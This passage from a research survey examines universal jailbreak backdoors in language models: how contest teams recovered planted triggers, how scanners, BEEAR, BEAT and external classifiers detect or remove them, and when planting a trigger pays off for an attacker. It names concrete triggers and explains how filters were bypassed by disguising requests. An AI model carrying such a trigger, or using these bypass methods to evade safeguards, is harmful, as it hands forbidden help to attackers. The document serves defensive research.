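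### How the two best teams narrowed the search

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 in these models, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens it uses. The trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data, so both teams expected those tokens' embeddings to have moved further than most. They could check this because all five models had started from the same weights.

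Let $v_i^r$ be the embedding of token $i$ in model $r$. The teams measured how far apart it was in two models:

$$d_{rs}(i)=\lVert v_i^r-v_i^s\rVert_2$$

A large distance means that the token moved in at least one of the two models, but it doesn't show which. Comparing model $r$ with all four of its siblings does. A token from $r$'s own trigger should have a large distance in every comparison, while a token from the trigger of model $s$ should have one only in the comparison with $s$.

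TML listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison and kept those that appeared on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for models 2 to 5. Fifty candidates can form only about 300 million five-token strings. The team then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers more harmful. The method left 480 candidates for model 1, which may partly explain its weaker result on that model.

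Models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, so the team's second method used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely.

Mitka averaged each token's distance from the four siblings and then looked for the best order of the top candidates. Running the reward model on every possible order would have been slow, so he compared the models' internal representations of each whole string. On model 5, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. His entry, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", was the planted trigger without its exclamation mark. On model 4 he recovered the exact trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice".

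A real defender usually has one suspect model, and Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would have several with matching embeddings, each trained on differently poisoned data. A defender might have the base model from which the suspect was trained, but ordinary training data also moves embeddings, so not every difference between the two would come from the poison. Comparing models trained on the same clean data cancels out most of these ordinary changes. The method may also work less well at lower poisoning rates, a question the organisers left for later research.

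The third team did not use the embedding comparison. It repeatedly recombined its best strings and improved them with GCG, the gradient search used to find adversarial suffixes. The triggers it submitted had about 65% of the planted triggers' total effect, but almost no effect on model 5. The method also relied on another poisoned model to supply the harmful answers that the search used as targets. All the teams knew that each model had a jailbreak backdoor and that its trigger belonged at the end of the prompt.

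### A string that works may not be the trigger

On model 4, TML's string was more harmful than the planted trigger (−7.09 against −5.18), although the two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues' results include another string that beat this trigger, at −6.02, although they write that TML's was the only entry to beat a planted one. Both entries are probably adversarial suffixes that exploit some other weakness. Even random strings had about 30% of the planted trigger's effect on this model.

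Mitka's incomplete trigger on model 5 worked almost as well as the full one, and a close match like that also shows roughly what the attacker planted. A string like TML's shows only that the model can be jailbroken, which is true of many unpoisoned models.

This difference matters less when the output is known. In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, each backdoor made the model write one particular text in response to a planted prompt. The organisers gave participants these texts and asked for the exact prompts that the attacker had tied to them. Participants could therefore check whether a guess produced the right text. The SaTML teams had no such text, because a jailbroken model should answer each request differently. They also earned credit for any string that made the answers harmful, whether or not an attacker had planted it.

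In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested a defender with less help. This defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or sibling models. Three kinds of gradient search, including GCG, found general-purpose jailbreak suffixes but never the planted trigger.

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates. This matters little for a one-token trigger, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but a defender looking for a phrase of several tokens would have no reason to include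 the right phrase.

A search that fails to find the trigger may still provide evidence that a model is backdoored. Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models became broadly easy to jailbreak, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful answers in backdoored models. To use this sign, a defender has to know how easy it is to jailbreak a comparable clean model.

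### Microsoft's scanner

Searching for a trigger is easier if candidates can be extracted from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any of the training data, and the scanner never changes the model.

The scanner relies on models memorising some of their poisoned training data. Chat software puts special markers before each user message, and a model given only these markers will often write a user message itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models tended to reproduce examples from the poisoned data, often including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, using many different settings for how the model picks its words, and extracts recurring pieces of text.

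It then adds each candidate string $x$ to the front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight three signals. A low score makes a string suspicious.

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much the prompt tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another and prompt tokens attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how unpredictable the answer is, with added penalties for strings that only make the model stop or repeat itself. A trigger that forces one output lowers the entropy because it makes the answer almost certain.

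The third term compares the answers with and without the candidate. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of the model's normal answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the $t$-th of them when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This score becomes very negative when a candidate string makes the normal answer unlikely. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring strings clearly changes what the model writes.

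Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeat a fixed hostile sentence and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample for a tool intended to check large public collections of models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18.

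The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), one token of the five-token trigger produced the fixed sentence about half the time. One string that worked every time on a Llama model shared little with the trigger except a punctuation mark. In one code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. As in the SaTML contest, the defender would know that something was wrong but not what the attacker had planted.

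Neither of these backdoors is a jailbreak, and the scanner would work less well on one that was. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention and entropy signals were weaker for insecure code, where the output depends on the request. A jailbroken model's answers also depend on the request, and they might even be less predictable than the refusals they replace, which tend to be formulaic.

The choice of test prompts is a more basic obstacle. To find the fixed-sentence backdoor, the scanner used questions such as "What is the capital of France?" A good jailbreak trigger leaves the answers to harmless questions unchanged, so the scanner could have the right string among its candidates and still not flag it. It would need to try harmful requests and check whether the model complies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add new tests for other behaviours, but the defender would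 have to suspect a jailbreak in advance.

Memorisation may also vary with how the attacker planted the trigger. The models in these tests learned from SFT data in which half the examples contained the trigger, while the jailbreak attacks on chat models needed a far smaller share. In PPO, the model trains on the answers it writes rather than on predicting the prompts, so it might memorise a trigger planted through human feedback less well.

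The scanner looks for fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew which bad behaviour to look for, searched models' internals for triggers defined by meaning. They recovered the triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

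### Training a model to produce its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* reports that asking a poisoned model for its trigger doesn't reveal it. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, poisoned through SFT with the trigger "SUDO", never produced the trigger when asked, even with 200 guesses per request. The paper attributes this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to go from A to B tends to be unable to go from B to A. The poisoned model had learned to comply when the trigger was present, but could not work back from compliance to the trigger.

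The researchers first trained the model on reversed copies of its fine-tuning data, so that it predicted the question from the answer. This alone barely helped. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a trigger and earns a reward if the guess works. To score a guess $s$, they added it to ten harmful requests and measured $R_{\text{ASR}}$, the share for which the poisoned model gave a harmful answer. The reward was

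$$R(s)=\frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,\big(1+R_{\text{length}}(s)\big)}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token and shrinks as the string gets longer. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is. One that works on eight of the ten requests earns 0.8 if it is one token long and about 0.6 if it has 20 tokens.

At first, the model guessed phrases from the request. Later it produced "SUDO" followed by irrelevant text, and finally "SUDO" alone. The average reward jumped to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The researchers had to store the best guesses and reuse them. In a run without this store, on a model with a different trigger, the right string came up 13 times, but training settled on a much weaker string.

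Once the model had produced good candidate triggers, the researchers added the best five to harmful requests, paired those requests with safe answers and trained the model again. The attack success rate of the real trigger fell from 79.4% to 4.7%. The rate of harmful answers without the trigger also fell, from 14.5% to 6.5%, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed.

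The same retraining did little when the candidates were wrong. The real trigger still worked 73.9% of the time after retraining with strings found by GCG, and 71.5% of the time with guesses the model made before reinforcement learning. Retraining against a string that works but wasn't the one planted can therefore leave the real trigger effective. For example, a defender who taught model 4 in the SaTML contest to refuse requests containing TML's string might well have left "ILoveAppleJuice" fully effective. Training against the wrong strings can also do harm, since Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training made their backdoors harder to detect.

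*From Poisoned to Aware* calls the result "backdoor self-awareness", but it can be described more plainly as trial and error that started from good guesses. Training on the reversed data had taught the model to write prompts that contained the trigger, and reinforcement learning failed without this training.

That step also limits who can use the method, because the defender needs the poisoned fine-tuning data, both to make the reversed copies and to retrain the model at the end. A company that trained a model on outside data could use it, but someone who only downloaded the finished model could not. The defender must also know which bad behaviour to reward. Of the 10,000 examples in the jailbreak dataset, 1,000 contained "SUDO", so a simple count of unusual strings might have found the trigger sooner.

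### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

The most direct approach is realignment, further safety training on clean examples in the hope that the backdoor will fade. Researchers disagree about how well it works. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls further safety training ineffective, citing Hubinger, Cao and Rando among others. But such training removed most of the effect of Cao and colleagues' short triggers. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older backdoors it tested did not withstand realignment and more specialised defences. Realignment seems worth trying, but a defender can't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

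Zeng and colleagues proposed a more targeted method called BEEAR. They compared the internal activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger and found that the trigger shifted them in much the same direction for every request. This fits the idea that a trigger turns off refusal by making one simple change inside the model. A defender can then look for the shift without finding the trigger itself.

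BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a single change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model start complying with many harmful requests at once. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on request $x$ after this change, and let $\ell$ be a loss that is small when the output matches a given answer. With $y^{\text{bad}}$ as the unwanted answer and $y^{\text{safe}}$ as the safe one, BEEAR finds

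$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

In the second step, BEEAR adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answers even with $\delta^*$ in place, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. It then searches for a new $\delta$ and repeats the process. For jailbreaks, the unwanted answer was only the word "Sure", and the safe answers were the model's own replies to requests without a trigger, so the defender needs no examples of the attack.

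Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, two of which came from the SaTML contest.

| Model | Success with the trigger, before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| SaTML model 1 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| SaTML model 5 | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Five Llama-2 chat models, poisoned through SFT | 82.5% to 90.8% | 0% to 9.2% |
| Model that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

BEEAR worked well on SaTML model 1, whose trigger no team had come close to matching. On one of the chat models, BEEAR took about 0.1 hours, while a comparable method that searched for strings took 11 to 23 hours. The string search worked well only when its string had the same length and position as the real trigger.

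The jailbreak figures come from counting refusal phrases in responses to 120 AdvBench prompts. AdvBench is repetitive, and BEEAR had trained on its other 400 prompts. A GPT-4 judge gave similar results. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, did not fall. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly measures style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

Later tests were less favourable to BEEAR. *From Poisoned to Aware* compared it with the paper's own method on five backdoors planted through SFT. The table shows how often each trigger still worked.

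| Backdoor | No defence | BEEAR | Retraining against the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreak planted with harmless-looking data | 67.3% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Lifting a restriction to one subject | 85.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 0% |

BEEAR also caused more damage here. On the model restricted to one subject, the score on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%, which suggests the model had begun refusing almost everything. On the gibberish model, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 39.7% to 11.9%. BEEAR's results therefore vary a lot between backdoors. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, and that method also had access to the poisoned data, so they don't show which method is better for someone who has only the model.

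CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works inside the model. According to *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, CROW relies on the observation that triggers make a model's internal signals change inconsistently from one layer to the next. During further training, it disturbs these signals and teaches the model to keep them consistent. BEEAR needs the defender to define safe and unwanted answers, while CROW targets a side effect that triggers might have regardless of the attacker's goal.

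Different backdoors may also share other internal features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds features that recur across several kinds of backdoor, including jailbreaks. Suppressing these features made attacks succeed less often, and amplifying them caused the planted behaviour without any trigger. The method worked less well on some attacks aimed at refusals and on backdoors planted by editing the weights directly.

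None of these methods lets the defender confirm that the backdoor is gone. The researchers could measure success because they knew the triggers. A defender who does not know the trigger sees the model refuse harmful requests both before and after treatment. Zeng and colleagues therefore stop BEEAR when the model's helpfulness score levels off, which does not directly measure whether the backdoor remains. They recommend applying the method to any model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

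### Checking messages as they arrive

A company can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect triggers when users send them. *Probe before you talk* (Yi et al., 2025) introduced BEAT, which combines each message with a harmful request that the model is known to refuse. The model should still refuse that request if the message is ordinary, but it becomes much more likely to comply if the message contains a jailbreak trigger.

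To measure the change, BEAT samples the first few words of the model's answer several times, both for the harmful request alone and for the request with the message attached. It flags the message if the distance between the two sets of samples is large. BEAT does not need access to the weights, and it does not need to identify which part of the message is the trigger. However, the trigger must work on the harmful request, as a universal trigger should. BEAT might miss a trigger that works on only one subject if the harmful request is about a different one.

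*From Poisoned to Aware* tested BEAT on 100 messages with triggers and 100 without. For the "SUDO" jailbreak, BEAT classified all of them correctly. It also caught 90% of the gibberish triggers, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean messages. But it caught fewer than 2% of the triggers for insecure code and for lifting a subject restriction. That is unsurprising, since neither backdoor has to affect how the model responds to a harmful request. More worryingly, BEAT caught only 0.8% of the triggers for the other jailbreak backdoor, so its perfect score on "SUDO" doesn't carry over to every jailbreak trigger.

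Checks for unnatural text did badly even on the trigger "SUDO". ONION, an older method that looks for words whose removal makes a text read more naturally, caught 7.8% of messages containing it. A filter given the recovered trigger caught 99.75%. A defender who knows the trigger can easily block it, although an attacker might get past the filter with a variant if the model also responds to near matches.

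In most of these tests, the backdoor had not been designed to withstand the defence. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* reports a jailbreak backdoor that remained effective against all seven defences tested.

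## What universality adds to the threat, and what it does not

What an attacker gains from a hidden trigger partly determines how much effort developers should put into finding one. Rando and Tramèr call universal jailbreak backdoors "much more powerful" than earlier backdoors on language models, but they don't define or measure power. The table compares their attack with fixed-effect backdoors. It also includes both kinds of adversarial suffix, because an attacker who wants forbidden answers could search for a suffix instead.

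| | Fixed-effect backdoor | Suffix fitted to one request | Universal suffix | Universal jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | During training, or later by editing the weights | After training, for each request | After training, once per model | During training, or later by editing the weights |
| Access needed | Training data or weights | Weights of the target or a similar model | Weights of the target or a similar model | Training data or weights |
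| Effort per new request | None, but the effect is always the same | A new search | None if the suffix works on it | None if the trigger works on it |
| Range of outputs | One chosen label, opinion or kind of output | An answer to that request, sometimes to others | Answers to many forbidden requests | Answers to forbidden requests in general |
| Who can use the string | Anyone, sometimes without knowing it | Anyone with the same request | Anyone who has it | Anyone who has it |
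| How a defender can find it | Odd training examples; scans for a fixed output; comparison with clean weights | Odd text in prompts; filters on the exchange | The same, or running the search before release | Odd training examples; trigger searches that test harmful requests; filters on the exchange |

### What is new about the trigger

Four things make a universal jailbreak backdoor attractive to an attacker. It works on requests the attacker had not thought of when planting it, it takes no extra work per request, other people can use it, and ordinary safety tests don't reveal it. Only the first is new compared with earlier backdoors. By 2020, rare-word triggers in BERT worked on any number of inputs and for anyone who typed them, and planting them barely changed the model's accuracy on inputs without them.

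The new advantage is still substantial because the attacker can wait until the model is on sale to choose what to ask about, such as fraud and malware.

Wide reach matters most when a harmful project needs many answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper on filters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a non-expert attempting a complex and dangerous process, who needs detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up and can't check whether they are right. They therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which they say "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". They call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on the vast majority of questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. Their term therefore covers fewer subjects than "universal jailbreak backdoor" does, but it also requires the answers to be detailed.

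If a project needs ten answers and a string works on each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is $p^{10}$. That is 35% when $p$ is 90% and 82% when $p$ is 98%, so an eight-point difference on a single request becomes a 47-point difference on the whole project. Real failures are not independent, and an attacker can reword a request that fails, so this calculation probably overstates the gap. Still, for the same reason, a trigger that fails in one topic out of four could be much less useful than its average success rate suggests.

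Rando and Tramèr compare the trigger to sudo, but sudo checks whether the user has permission, and the trigger works for anyone who types it. The attacker can therefore sell or publish it, but sharing it makes it easier to discover. Each new user might leak it to the developer, who could then block it, and the string would appear repeatedly in the developer's logs, next to harmful requests that the model had answered. An attacker who wants the trigger to last probably has reason to share it with few people.

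Universality should make a trigger harder to find with Microsoft's scanner, which works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). But it should make the trigger easier to catch with BEAT, which checks whether an incoming message makes the model comply with a harmful request chosen by the defender.

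### The cost of planting and the cost of searching

Suppose that planting a trigger costs $P$ and that finding a suffix for one request costs $s$. After $n$ requests, the attacker who searches has paid $ns$, so planting is cheaper once

$$n>\frac{P}{s}$$

If planting a trigger takes 200 hours of work and each suffix search takes 2 (both figures are invented), the two attacks take the same amount of work at 100 requests. An attacker with a handful of questions would do better to search for suffixes, while one who wants to answer other people's questions for money might prefer to plant a trigger.

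A universal suffix removes most of this advantage because an attacker also computes it only once. If fitting a suffix to 25 requests takes as much computation as 25 separate searches, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' estimate implies, it takes 50 hours and saves time over separate searches after the 25th request. The planted trigger takes 200 hours, so it never takes less time than the suffix if both strings work on every request.

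Neither string will work on every request, though. Let $a_t$ be the share of requests on which the trigger works, $a_u$ the share on which the universal suffix works, and $U$ the cost of finding that suffix. If the attacker runs a separate search for each request that fails, the total costs are

$$P+(1-a_t)\,n\,s\qquad\text{and}\qquad U+(1-a_u)\,n\,s$$

When the trigger works on more requests than the suffix, its total cost grows more slowly, and the two are equal at

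$$n^*=\frac{P-U}{(a_t-a_u)\,s}$$

With success rates of 95% for the trigger and 85% for the suffix, $n^*$ is 750 requests. The trigger's wider reach would therefore be worthwhile only for someone with many requests. Published results don't establish that triggers have this advantage, because the success rates of Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes and Cao and colleagues' planted triggers overlap.

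Failed searches change the comparison more. If only one search in four yields a usable universal suffix, the expected time to get one rises to 200 hours, the same as planting the trigger. The attacker has to search again whenever a model update breaks the suffix, so a planted trigger may take less time over several updates if it survives them. Planting can fail too. If it succeeds one time in four, the expected time is 800 hours, assuming the attacker can keep trying. These hours also leave out the risk of being caught, which an annotator who falsifies labels faces and someone running a search on their own computer doesn't.

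*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took people to find universal jailbreaks. Participants tried to get Anthropic models protected by filters to answer eight questions about weapons. On an older filter system, they found four strategies that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. On a newer system, they found only one, which took 100 hours. These times leave out everyone who failed. Participants sent about 695,000 queries to the older system and 226,000 to the newer one, so the expected effort per success was much greater than these times.

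The figures also cover prompting strategies in general, not just suffixes, and the attackers spent much of their effort getting past the filters. They would still have had to do that with a planted trigger.

### What the model can already do

A jailbreak trigger lets the user use knowledge and skills that the model already has. If a model can't write working malware even when it doesn't refuse, the trigger won't help. The same backdoor is therefore more dangerous in a more capable model.

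This lets developers estimate the damage without finding the trigger. Sharma and colleagues generated data for their filters using "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic trains to be helpful but not to avoid harm. A developer can test such a version of its own model to get a rough upper limit on what a jailbreak trigger could unlock, since the trigger can at best make the released model behave like the unrestricted one. A fixed-effect backdoor has no comparable limit, because the attacker can teach the model an output it would never otherwise have produced, such as a particular false claim or command.

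Someone who has a model's weights can get forbidden answers without a trigger by fine-tuning the refusals away or suppressing the refusal direction in the model's activations. If a company sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a customer may not need the weights.

In an open model, a backdoor therefore mainly adds concealment. This could matter if the attacker publishes a model that refuses properly in tests and a company builds a public service on it. The attacker would then have a secret way past the service's refusals. But if the attacker only wants information, they could get the same answers by running an unrestricted copy themselves. The trigger becomes more valuable if the company has connected the model to something the attacker lacks, such as private records or the power to act on customers' accounts.

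An attacker therefore has the most reason to plant a jailbreak trigger in a closed model that is more capable than any open one. Outsiders can't edit its weights, and suffixes found on other models may not transfer to it. Such a model is also the hardest to poison, because the attacker has to get data into the developer's training set and the backdoor has to survive everything the developer does afterwards.

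### Filters outside the model

A trigger that stops a model from refusing does not directly affect a separate filter. Because the request and the answer are both in plain words, a classifier should recognise the exchange fairly easily.

Sharma and colleagues built filters of this kind from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model generate examples of each and fine-tuned other language models to tell them apart. One classifier reads the user's message, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

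To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to attack it and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report looked like a success until the researchers found a software error that had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. The prototype refused far more often than later versions, so it was not ready for general use.

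With an improved version of the filters, trained to block information about chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The model's own refusals stopped only 14% of these attempts, and the filters stopped most of the others. This result is the most relevant one for backdoors because a trigger can switch off only the model's own refusals. A trigger should therefore weaken the combined system much less than it weakens the model alone. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the robustness of the classifiers. Both teams tested jailbreaks made by prompting, however, so applying their results to planted triggers is an inference.

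Some attackers got past the older filters by disguising the request or the answer, but two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker with a trigger might have to disguise the exchange too, which would remove much of the trigger's appeal: getting an answer that uses the model's full ability by asking an ordinary question.

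Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half the rate. Two cases are too few to measure the improvement well. If every query had been equally likely to succeed against either system, the newer one would have done at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

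Their final system uses less compute. A simple check on the protected model's internal activations screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines the suspicious ones. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That is strong evidence of robustness, but an interim version also withstood every universal attack in the bounty programme, and experts outside the programme still broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

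The main limit of these results is that both papers tested filters on CBRN weapons. Filters would narrow what a universal trigger can unlock, but it could still unlock help with fraud, harassment or anything else that a company's filters don't cover. Filters also protect only models that a company runs for its users, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filters out.

A filter could also have its own backdoor. Anthropic's classifiers are fine-tuned language models, and if a company trains its filter and its chat model on the same poisoned pre-training data, both might learn the same trigger. The trigger would have to affect the filter differently, by making it label a harmful exchange as harmless. Kurita and colleagues used rare words to produce that effect in a detector of toxic posts. The experiments on jailbreak backdoors did not test whether a trigger that stops refusals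 could also mislead a filter.

### Harm that nobody asks for

A jailbreak trigger does nothing until someone who knows it uses it in a request, whereas a fixed-effect backdoor can harm people who don't know it exists. This difference matters more for agents, because they run commands and change files as well as writing text.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) describes how someone who can edit a capable agent's weights could make it carry out a hidden malicious instruction. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research justified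 preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Two days after the first report, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and model files could make coding agents run malicious code.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. That comparison can reveal tampering that happened between the developer and the user, but not a backdoor that entered through the developer's own training data, because the original weights would contain it too.

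These agent backdoors make Rando and Tramèr's claim hard to accept as a general ranking. Their universal backdoor gives an attacker a much wider choice of outputs than earlier ones did. But a single command can be enough to let an attacker run other software on a victim's computer, and the damage depends on the agent's permissions. A thief who wants access to a company's files gains little from a model that will also answer questions about weapons. A universal jailbreak trigger is the more powerful tool for someone seeking forbidden information, who has no use for a backdoor that always produces the same command.

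The distinction could become less clear if someone planted a jailbreak trigger in an agent. Agents read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, so an attacker might be able to put both the trigger and a harmful request in that text. The user would not have to ask for anything. The main experiments on universal jailbreak backdoors used chat models, so they don't show whether this would work.
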